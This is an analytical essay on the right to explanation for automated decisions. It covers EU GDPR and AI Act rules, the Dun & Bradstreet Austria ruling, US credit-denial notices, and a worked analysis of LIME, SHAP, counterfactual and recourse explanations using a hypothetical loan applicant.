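The reasons for having a rule matter in both Vredenburgh's and Lazar's accounts, but most explanation software doesn't provide them. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that designers should. A factor ranking might show Bob that his debts counted against him, whereas a justification would explain why the bank thinks it right to refuse people on that basis and why it leaves the assessment to a model.

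Kolářová and Schmude expect justifications to help people judge whether a system is legitimate and decide whether to accept or challenge a result. They also think that an institution that has to state its aims will give more thought to them, and that others can then hold it to what it said. They propose that justifications should be:

- normative, describing the values and intentions behind a system rather than its technical features;
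- argumentative, including the points of view of different people involved;
- challengeable, inviting the reader to disagree instead of presenting the institution's view as fact;
- relational, suited to the relationship between the institution and the person reading.

Kolářová and Schmude illustrate this with a system the Austrian employment service AMS planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work, so that counsellors could decide what support to offer. Austria stopped the plan in 2020. One of their sample justifications addresses whether a wrong classification can harm people and gives information on both sides. Another lists the ethical principles that, according to the institution, guided the system's development. They suggest that a further sheet could describe whether the system meets these principles in practice.

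That further sheet seems essential, because a list of principles doesn't show whether the system follows them. Kolářová and Schmude warn that a justification can satisfy its readers while the system discriminates, so they want justifications to accompany factual explanations. Their paper sets out a position and doesn't test the samples on jobseekers. It cites a project by Lee and colleagues in which people affected by a food donation system helped to choose its priorities, and became more willing to accept decisions that sent food elsewhere. But those people had a say in the system and didn't just read somebody else's reasons.

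A jobseeker who can't change her counsellor or afford a dispute may still value knowing what the agency was trying to achieve, because she can then at least judge for herself whether it treated her fairly. But Kolářová and Schmude hold that institutions, not the people they govern, should be responsible for checking whether decisions are correct, and that people need simple ways to trigger a review. They warn that when a law gives individuals the responsibility without an easy way to exercise it, people stop paying attention and give up their rights, as with cookie notices on websites.

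### Whether the demand is excessive

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be useful but doubts that there is a right to them. When a model is very complex, nobody may be able to say which factors made the difference. Even when someone can, that may not be what the affected person needs to know. Suppose a mortgage lender refuses an applicant because she has no long-term loan history. She might reasonably ask why that counts. A loan history might show that people handle credit responsibly, or it might merely be more common among the affluent, which would make the rule harder to defend. She is asking for a reason, and Taylor thinks it may make no sense to ask software for its reasons.

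The people behind the software have reasons, even if the software doesn't. Kolářová and Schmude point out that human choices enter every kind of automated decision system, including those that derive their own rules from data, because somebody chose the goal. The lender could therefore say why it lets loan history count. Taylor anticipates this objection and replies that companies often keep such reasons secret too. But a company can disclose its reasons whenever it likes, so its secrecy is a weak argument against requiring it to do so.

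Taylor also objects that a right to explanation would subject banks, schools, hospitals and governments to far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to bank managers. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg reject the right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, because they consider it often unnecessary, impossible to fulfil or poorly suited to securing its intended benefits. Huang and Grote see these critics as sharing a worry about a double standard, where we would demand more of algorithms than of the procedures they replace. Human officials can't always explain their decisions either, and may invent reasons afterwards.

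The charge of a double standard has little force against Vredenburgh, who asks the same of human bureaucracies as of algorithms and notes that employers and public bodies already have to give reasons for many decisions. Lazar adds that an institution can report the procedure it followed, the evidence it used and who had the authority to decide without knowing what anyone was thinking. The objection about cost is more serious because providing free experts is expensive, even though general descriptions of rules are cheap. An authority that automated its decisions to employ fewer caseworkers also won't want to be required to rehire them.

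According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo argue that people need statistical literacy and knowledge of the field to interpret an algorithmic explanation correctly, and that we can't presuppose either in laypeople. This is a good reason not to give Bob a page of factor weights, but it isn't a reason to withhold the debts in his file, since he needs no statistics to recognise that one of them isn't his. An adviser could also explain what he can't follow. The objection remains strong for claimants without an adviser, and a right to explanation that ignored it would mostly benefit well-educated people.

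### Judging results instead of reasons

Taylor proposes evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility, that is enough to object to it, regardless of how it works internally. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

Focusing on outcomes is attractive for people with no means to act, because it requires nothing of them. A regulator or research team could do the work and find patterns that no single claimant would notice. Taylor admits it is unclear how well this focus would serve all the purposes of explanation, such as helping people take control of their own affairs.

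A more basic problem is that outcomes can be hard to observe. Lazar gives the example of a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts that he would be rearrested if released. Nobody can check that prediction, because the defendant is not released. Similarly, a bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Lazar accepts that we can tolerate a medical treatment that works for unknown reasons, but in medicine researchers can run trials, and doctors generally want what their patients want. Neither is true of many systems that govern people. He also thinks results are not all that matters, since people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

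Statistics on outcomes, like certification by experts, would not help Bob with his namesake's debt. So it seems better to use these statistics alongside explanations than in place of them. Vredenburgh describes such an arrangement in American discrimination law, where an employer whose hiring shows a troubling statistical pattern must justify its practice. Rejected applicants don't have to uncover the pattern on their own.

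### When explanations serve the decision-maker

Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, argue that a bad explanation can do harm, whereas most of these objections treat it as useless or expensive. They identify several functions of the legal duty to give reasons. The duty puts social pressure on officials, which improves their decisions. Reasons also show respect for the person as someone capable of understanding and responding, and help that person obtain due process. They strengthen the institution's authority by making it look accountable and legitimate.

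Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think that only the last of these functions remains when software generates the explanation. Having to explain its decisions doesn't make a model more careful, because it doesn't worry about defending them. It is also unclear whether machine-generated text shows a person respect or counts as an explanation in law. The text may still persuade people to trust the system, and an institution could exploit that. In *Algorithmic Explainability*, Babic and Cohen (2023) are similarly dismissive of explainable AI, which they call "fool's gold".

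Wasserman Rozen and colleagues reason from the purposes of legal rules, so experiments would have to test whether such explanations actually increase trust. Their claim that these explanations fail the decision subject is also too sweeping, because an automatically produced list of the facts used could show Bob the bank's mistake. But they have identified a real imbalance, since a persuasive explanation benefits the bank whether or not Bob can act on it, and benefits Bob only if he can. The imbalance grows as people become less able to act. This is also a problem for Kolářová and Schmude, who see it as an advantage that justifications can make unfavourable decisions easier to accept. Easier acceptance is good for a claimant if the decision was correct, but if it was wrong, she may give up money she was entitled to.

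AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have generative AI analyse the transcripts and evidence from unemployment benefit hearings and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify each claim. The aim is to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review the recommendation, then sign or revise it. Claimants would receive a ruling with reasons and an official's signature, but those without an adviser would have little chance of telling whether the referee had thought the case through or just agreed with the recommendation.

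## Legal rules on what an explanation must contain

European Union law gives some decision subjects a right to an explanation that they can enforce in court, whichever moral argument for it is best. The right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on how organisations may use information about people. Three of its articles work together:

- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. There are exceptions if a contract makes such a decision necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, people can at least demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.
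- Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. If it makes decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, point 1(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.
- Article 12 concerns the form of the answer, which has to be concise, intelligible, easily accessible and in plain language.

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. It mentions an explanation of a decision only in Recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights by themselves. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the question for fully automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 2025).

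### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment rated her as too great a risk. The assessment came from a credit-scoring company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to tell her more than it already had.

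A company told a woman her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in calculating it. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

CK had won, but the company gave her nothing further. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act because it thought the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and this time the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to hand over. The expert's minimum list contained:

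- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value, as when everyone in an age band gets the same points.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court had good reason to care about checking, because the information CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but according to the profile behind the refusal, she couldn't be relied on for €10 a month. The court reasoned that the right would be useless if a company could satisfy the law with a false answer. In February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR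 requires.

### What the Court of Justice decided

In February 2025, more than five years after CK's first victory, the Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used, even if the system is complex. The Court's main reason was that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so the law puts contestation ahead of recourse.

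Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might instead accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the Court said only that this could be sufficient in a case like this one, and it did not say which data the company should vary. If the company described only the effect of a higher income, CK would not learn whether her sex or address had counted against her.

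The words "actually applied" appear to make faithfulness a legal requirement. Even a clear and helpful explanation would breach Article 15 if the company had reached its score another way. If the Vienna court confirms the discrepancy in CK's case, the company must also explain how it reached the unfavourable result.

However, the Court did not adopt the expert's list, and CK may not be able to check the explanation herself. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Having an authority or court decide is a reasonable way to stop companies from judging their own secrecy claims, but it means that a person who suspects a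 false explanation depends on an official to investigate. CK had a lawyer and pursued her case for years, which is a lot to expect of people who lose a €10 phone contract.

Mistakes in the data are easier to deal with. The Court pointed out that the general part of Article 15, not point 1(h), gives people access to their own data so that they can check it. Bob could use this right to get a copy of his file, find his namesake's debt and ask the bank to correct the file, whether or not a human had taken part in the decision.

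The judgment requires an explanation to include little justification. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, mention research that linked dog ownership to poorer creditworthiness. A lender could accurately tell an applicant that her dog had counted against her, and she would still not know why it should. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports that guidelines from European data protection authorities advise organisations to say why they consider each category of data relevant. The guidelines also suggest that lenders tell applicants that they regularly test their scoring methods for fairness. The advice on relevance would give an applicant a reason she could challenge, but any lender can say that it tests for fairness. Both are non-binding recommendations of good practice.

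### When a human makes the final decision

Article 22 leaves many people out because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a caseworker looks at a risk score, reads the rest of the file and then makes her own decision, the claimant can't rely on the ruling in CK's case to find out how the system produced the score, but can still ask for their own data.

An official's signature does not always take a decision outside Article 22. The Court had paused CK's case while it decided another about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. In December 2023 it held in the SCHUFA case that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The same reasoning should help a claimant whose caseworker approves whatever the system recommends. But she would have to know how much the caseworker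 relied on the system, and the office holds that evidence. Two claimants could therefore receive identical letters signed by the same official, though only one of them had a right to learn the logic behind the system's recommendation.

If a law authorises fully automated decisions, Article 22 leaves it to that law to set "suitable measures" to protect people, and doesn't itself guarantee them human intervention or a chance to contest the decision. This gap matters for public services because a benefits office is more likely to rely on such a law than on a contract or consent. Its claimants can still ask for an explanation under Article 15, but what they can do with it depends on their country. State and colleagues note that France and Hungary have written an explicit right to an explanation into national law.

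### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's right to an explanation covers many of the people whom the GDPR leaves out. Article 86, on the AI Act Service Desk page, applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

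The right covers most of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive applications. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) explains that the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but that entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. A person whom a bank rejects on suspicion of fraud may therefore have less protection than one it rejects as a poor credit risk.

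Article 86 does not say how detailed the explanation has to be. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a consumer manual that the Research Institute, an Austrian research centre, wrote for the country's social affairs ministry, says it should include the data about the person, the main criteria and how much each influenced the result, and the consequences of the decision. It should also say how far humans took part, whether they could correct the system and whether they did, which is information a claimant needs if she suspects that nobody read her file.

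The manual contains a model letter and says people can also make their request orally, which would help those who struggle with writing. It says companies should reply free of charge within a month and must tell people about the right when notifying them of a decision. None of this is in the text of Article 86. The manual bases the duty to tell people on the fact that they can't use a right they have never heard of. This is sensible, but a company could dispute it.

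### A right that nobody can use yet

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, before most of its rules on high-risk systems had started to apply. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Many summaries give only December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems, which leaves it unclear whether the right to an explanation has been delayed too.

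Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027, but it does not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

This makes no practical difference for now, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, and until they apply, no system legally counts as high-risk. The European Commission confirmed this reading when the reform was still a proposal, writing in its slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that duties such as those in Article 86 may already apply but "do not yet have practical effect". The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them is in Section 3, so it has also moved to December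 2027.

Even then, the Act will apply to systems that were in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a benefit claimant may have to wait until then. Private lenders have no such deadline. If Bob's bank keeps its present model unchanged, he may never be able to use Article 86 against it.

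Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an article arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. That seems right for fully automated decisions, particularly after CK's case. But Article 86 adds something new for decisions that a human makes with a system's help. Lawyers still disagree about the boundary between the two rights, so the Austrian manual advises people to invoke both in the same request.

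### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, including the rules on automated decisions in Article 22. The EU is still negotiating these changes. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that full automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

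The proposal could also make it harder for people challenging a decision to get their data. According to EDRi, organisations could refuse, delay or charge for a request for personal data if it had any purpose other than data protection. A claimant who wants her file to win back her housing benefit has another purpose, and so would Bob if he wanted his data to get the loan. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU's data protection bodies objected, saying that using the right of access for other purposes should not automatically count as abuse. They also asked for clarification of the changes on automated decisions.

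An early draft by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The current articles remain in force until the two sides agree on a text.

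### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, the notice must either give the specific reasons or say that the applicant can request them within 60 days, so applicants don't need to know beforehand that they have a right to reasons. The same duty applies whether a loan officer or a model made the decision.

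The lender has to give the principal reasons, and Regulation B does not let it say merely that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. This rule would have barred an answer like the one CK received. But under the official commentary, lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. They can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time. In effect, the law requires a short ranking of factors without their weights.

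If Bob lived in the United States, he might therefore read in the notice that his debts were too high and be puzzled, because he has hardly any. If the bank relied on a credit report, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles him to a free copy and lets him dispute errors in it. He needs the notice to know where to look and the report to find the debt that isn't his. These rules don't help somebody whose welfare payments have stopped, because they only cover credit and similar uses of credit reports.

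| | Who must act first | What the decision-maker must say | By when | Help or accessible form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 12 and 15 | The person asks for the explanation | Procedure and principles actually applied, and which personal data it used | One month, or up to three for complex requests | Plain language and an easily accessible form; no adviser |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No deadline in the Article | "Clear and meaningful"; no adviser |
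| US credit rules | The lender sends a notice, but the applicant may have to ask for the reasons | Specific principal reasons | Usually 30 days from a completed application, or from a request for reasons | No adviser |

Laws on disability discrimination may separately require an organisation to provide the explanation in large print or audio. But none of the three regimes in the table requires it to have someone go through the explanation with the person. Under the European rules, people must also request an explanation, so the rules work best for those who already know that a system was involved and whom to ask.

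### What legal experts thought of machine-generated explanations

A company might use standard explanation software to comply with the GDPR. State and colleagues tested how people who know the law view the output of such software. They invented a case in which a bank uses an automated system to decide on a customer's credit application, and produced several kinds of explanation for it. Some were factor rankings from SHAP, a widely used program that assigns each input a positive or negative contribution to the result, either for a single decision or, by averaging, for the system as a whole. Others were contrastive explanations, which present a similar case with a different outcome.

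State and colleagues surveyed nine academics and professionals who work on law and AI through an online questionnaire, and held six follow-up interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. Their views on legality were mixed, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts tended to judge an explanation by whether it would let the customer exercise her rights, which is also how the Court of Justice approached CK's case.

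Nine people are too few to show what lawyers in general think, and the researchers designed the study before the AI Act was final. The bank was fictional, so none of the participants had actually been refused credit by it. Legal experts may also want information that an ordinary applicant would never ask for. Still, if people who deal with automated decisions professionally struggled to understand these explanations, the explanations are probably not intelligible enough for a bank to send to customers unchanged.

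In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (2025), Douglas goes further and argues that the post hoc explanations such software produces are approximations, too unreliable to be a basis for overturning an unfair decision. He would allow fully automated decisions only with models simple enough to read directly. His objection is strong against factor rankings, especially now that an explanation has to describe what the company actually did. It is weaker against the Court's suggestion, because the company can change CK's address, run the same model again and report whether CK would have passed, with no approximation involved.

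## Formal analysis of factor rankings and counterfactuals

Factor rankings and counterfactual explanations both come from calculations, so we can work out on paper what they will include and what they will leave out. A very small model is enough to show the main problems. Suppose Bob's bank scores applicants like this, with income in thousands of euros:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

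The bank approves anyone who scores at least 1.0. According to Bob's file, he earns €20,000, has missed one payment and has lived at his address for two years. He scores 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the bank refuses him. But the missed payment belongs to the other man with his name. Without it, Bob would score 1.0 and get the loan.

This rule is short enough to explain without special software. But because we know the rule and the mistake, we can check whether each method would lead Bob to the mistake.

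### How LIME ranks factors

Sweden's public employment service has used LIME to explain decisions about job support. The method comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and it works on any model, because it only needs to feed in data and read off the results. For one person, it goes through these steps:

1. The program makes up a large number of variations on the person's data, for example 5,000.
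2. It runs the model on each variation and records the result.
3. It gives each variation a weight, which is greater the closer the variation is to the real person.
4. It picks a small number of factors and finds the weighted sum of them that best imitates the recorded results.
5. It lists those factors with their weights in the sum.

In mathematical terms, the program looks for the simple model g that minimises

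L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g imitates the bank's model f on the variations, with π weighting each variation by its closeness. Ω penalizes complexity and can be as crude as a limit of ten factors.

The bank's model is a weighted sum, so if LIME works directly with Bob's three numbers, it will recover the bank's weights. These weights alone don't determine which factor ranks first. Missed payments have the largest weight, but that compares one missed payment with €1,000 of income and one year at an address. It may be fairer to compare typical differences between applicants. If these are €10,000 of income, half a missed payment and three years at an address, they change the score by 0.4, 0.25 and 0.3, so missed payments rank last instead of first.

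SHAP ranks factors by comparing the person with an average. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reproduces the formula. SHAP calculates how much the model's expected output changes when it adds one factor to those already known, then averages this change over all the combinations of other factors. If the model simply adds up weighted factors, and the factors are unrelated, the result for each factor is its weight times the person's distance from the average. If the average applicant earns €30,000, has half a missed payment and has lived at the same address for five years, Bob loses 0.4 for his income, 0.3 for his address and 0.25 for the missed payment.

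The choice of average can change the ranking. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes the official commentary on American credit rules, which suggests two ways to find the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can compare the applicant with the average for all applicants, which puts Bob's income first, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the minimum needed to pass. Suppose this second group earns €24,000 on average, has 0.4 missed payments and has lived at the same address for three years. Bob then loses most for the missed payment (0.3), followed by his income (0.16) and his address (0.1).

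Both rankings are accurate and the commentary allows both, but only the comparison with applicants who just passed puts the mistake at the top. The bank could list every factor if there were three, but not if there were hundreds. According to Barocas and colleagues, American lenders in practice give no more than four reasons.

More complicated models cause two further problems. LIME's variations are partly random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this sampling makes the explanation itself uncertain. The explanation can also depend on the size of the neighbourhood. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) fits several straight lines to a wavy score curve around the same point. A higher input appears to raise or lower the score depending on how wide a stretch of the curve the line covers.

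Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if a model is highly non-linear near the person's case, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the weighted sum fits the model and showing the result to the reader. Afroogh and colleagues are more critical, pointing out that such an explainer is a second model, and that if it matched the first completely, the first would not have been a black box. The second model must therefore be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

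A rough ranking can still expose a serious fault to someone who knows what ought to matter. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" that have nothing to do with either. An engineer who sees this knows the program is no good. Bob similarly knows his own payment history, so even an approximate list would help him if it included missed payments.

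### How a program finds a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues proposed to leave the model closed and ask which similar person would have got a different result. The program looks for altered data x′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is Bob's data, x′ is an altered version of it, f(x′) is the score for that version, and y′ is the score he needs, 1.0. The squared term measures how far the altered version's score is from 1.0, and d measures how far the altered data is from his real data. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and tries again until the score is close enough to 1.0.

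Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = sum over all factors k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures typical spread. For income, it is the median distance between each person's income and the median income. Dividing each factor's difference by its MAD makes differences in euros comparable with differences in years. Adding up these scaled differences also tends to produce explanations that change only one or two factors, which are easier to read.

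Bob needs another 0.5. With the typical differences from above as the spreads, there are three ways to get there by changing a single factor:

| Change | Typical spread | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| €12,500 more income | €10,000 | 1.25 |
| Five more years at the address | 3 years | 1.67 |
| One missed payment fewer | 0.5 | 2.0 |

No combination of these changes is smaller than the income change alone, so the program reports that the bank would have approved Bob if he had earned €32,500. This explanation is short, clear and faithful to the model, but it hides his ground for appeal, because he learns that he should earn more and has no reason to ask about missed payments.

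Wachter and colleagues hoped for the opposite. They intended their method partly as a "guided audit" of the data, so that someone with a large file would not have to check every entry. This works when changing the wrong entry is also the smallest change by the method's measure. In Bob's case, that depends on how much other people's missed payments vary. If the typical spread were 1 instead of 0.5, removing his missed payments would count as a change of only 1.0, and the bank's letter would have mentioned them.

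Rare entries, such as missed payments, are a particular problem. If more than half of applicants have none, the median absolute deviation is zero, and a programmer must substitute another number because the formula divides by it. If that number is small, the program will avoid counterfactuals that change missed payments, even though a single wrong entry may have decided the case.

### Recourse when some things cannot change

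Nobody can become ten years younger, and many ordinary counterfactuals are barely more practical. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search only among changes that the person could make. Their program looks for an action a that will

minimise cost(a; x), provided that f(x + a) = approval and a is in A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions open to this person. It allows no change to age, and a doctorate can go from "no" to "yes" but not back. If no permitted action leads to approval, the program proves that the person has no recourse. The method covers models that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as the one at Bob's bank does.

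Bob can't undo a past payment, so the permitted change to that factor is zero. Suppose he could earn at most €5,000 more. That would add 0.2 to his score, and he would need another three years at his address to add the remaining 0.3. The total cost would be 1.5. If he needs the loan within a year, he can reach only 0.8 and has no recourse. The bank could tell him so, which would be kinder than suggesting a pay rise he can't get.

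But the restriction that makes the advice realistic also removes the missed payment from the search, so this program could list every action open to Bob without showing him the mistake. In an experiment on young borrowers, Ustun and colleagues treated past late payments as changeable, so the suggestions for a 28-year-old include having one fewer. That is odd advice for someone who did pay late, but Bob needs to read it because it points to the mistake.

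Their experiments also show that recourse depends on choices that engineers may regard as routine. Using records of 30,000 credit card holders, they built nine models that differed in how strongly the training procedure favoured short formulas. The models were about equally accurate, but as the formulas got shorter, fewer of the refused people had any recourse. Among those who did, the median person had to move at least 39 places out of 100 in the ranking of people on some factor, up from 20 with the longest formulas.

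The people without recourse could not change their outcome because the model considered whether they had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest considering whether they had defaulted recently instead. That change to the model would have helped these people more than any explanation could.

Another experiment used 150,000 credit records and left people under 35 out of the training data. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66, compared with 0.14 when the training data included them. In a German dataset of 1,000 people, the cost differed between men and women with similar predicted risk, even though the model didn't use gender. These results are calculations on old records. Nobody tried to follow the advice, so experiments with people are needed to show whether they can use counterfactuals.

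### Which faulty decisions a counterfactual reveals

Huang and Grote consider several reasons why someone might demand that a decision be revoked. They conclude that whether a counterfactual would help depends on what went wrong.

The right counterfactual can be excellent evidence of discrimination. If an employer would have interviewed a rejected applicant had he been white, with everything else the same, the applicant has a concrete complaint. Wachter and colleagues produced a similar case when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores. For the black students in their examples, the counterfactuals that reached an average prediction changed both test score and race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

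Ruling out discrimination would also require testing combinations of characteristics. Huang and Grote note that a model might reject an applicant it would have accepted as a white man, even if changing only race or only gender would not have been enough. Three such characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. Testing them all can still miss indirect discrimination. Counting years at an address may disadvantage recent immigrants, but changing only Bob's nationality would not affect his score, because the formula doesn't include nationality. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are the best way to find systematic bias, and they are clearly right about this.

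A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan named Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern makes sense for most people. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a good clue that the model is wrong about him, provided he knows enough about diet, iron and his own illness to recognise it.

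A counterfactual helps people find mistakes in their data only by luck. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show debts too high for her income. If the letter gives the debt-to-income ratio she would have needed, she can calculate that hers is already low enough. If it gives something else, she learns nothing, just as Bob learns nothing from a sentence about his income. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct.

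That would solve Bob's problem, but it wouldn't catch every mistake in a formula. Suppose the bank's policy gives income a weight of 0.07 and a programmer typed 0.04. Bob should have scored 1.1, even with the missed payment. Every fact in his file could be right, and the counterfactual would accurately describe the mistyped rule. Somebody has to compare the program with the policy to find the mistake, and an applicant can't do that.

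### A few questions and a caseworker

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people choose the counterfactuals. A rejected applicant could put a limited number of "what if" questions to the model, chosen with help from a caseworker who knows the law, the statistics and the field. The organisation would then no longer make the selection, which would draw on what people know about their own lives. Yaojun could ask about his diet and his illness, and a caseworker who had seen similar cases might suggest doing so.

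The number of questions has to be limited because the answers can reveal the model or private information about the people in its training data. In Bob's case, three answers would be enough to reveal the model. If he learns that €12,500 of income, five years at an address and one missed payment are each worth the same, and guesses that the model is a weighted sum, he knows the bank's whole approval rule. Larger models take more questions to reconstruct, but people can pool their answers. Ustun and colleagues mention an attempt in Germany to reconstruct the SCHUFA credit score by crowdsourcing.

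Someone who can ask only a few questions is unlikely to find a mistake they don't know about. Bob believes he has no missed payments, so he is unlikely to ask what would happen if he had none. He first needs to see his file, which European law already lets him request. A single question would then be very useful, because running the model again without the missed payment would prove that the mistake led to the loan being refused. The proposal therefore works best when people can also see their files. It is even more useful for suspected discrimination, where the file may be correct and the person already has a suspicion to test.

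The caseworker is the expensive part of the proposal but is probably essential, because, as Huang and Grote concede, people often won't know which facts about themselves are relevant. They leave open how much cost is tolerable and who should employ the caseworkers. A bank employee would know the model well but would be looking for evidence against the bank, while a charity's adviser would be on the affected person's side but might know nothing about the model. Huang and Grote present the arrangement as one possible form of support and have not tested it. Their warning that counterfactuals alone are not a cheap solution is better supported than the details of their proposal.

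### What the advice takes for granted

Advice on recourse assumes that the decision was correct. Bob's letter puts the burden on him to earn more, when the bank should correct its file. Barocas and colleagues add that such advice can mislead people into thinking they controlled the outcome when it depended on something like race.

It also assumes the model will stay the same. Lenders routinely retrain their models when the economy or borrowers' behaviour changes. Suppose it takes Bob a year to find a job that pays €32,500. His score is then 1.3 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1, but the bank has raised its threshold to 1.2 and refuses him again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that an organisation could freeze the model for that person, or agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a certain time. Either would be fair to Bob, but a lender that expects a recession has an obvious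 reason not to make such a commitment.

Even if the model stays the same, other factors may change along with the one in the letter. If Bob has to move house for the new job, he starts again with zero years at his address and scores 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. He has done what the bank told him and still doesn't qualify. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem with length of employment, since changing jobs is one of the main ways to earn more. Ustun and colleagues propose adding a list of what must not change. This is sensible, but it makes the letter longer and reveals more of the model.

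A person can also overshoot the change that an explanation suggests. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed for five or more. If the lender tells an applicant to stay longer, the applicant could wait too long.

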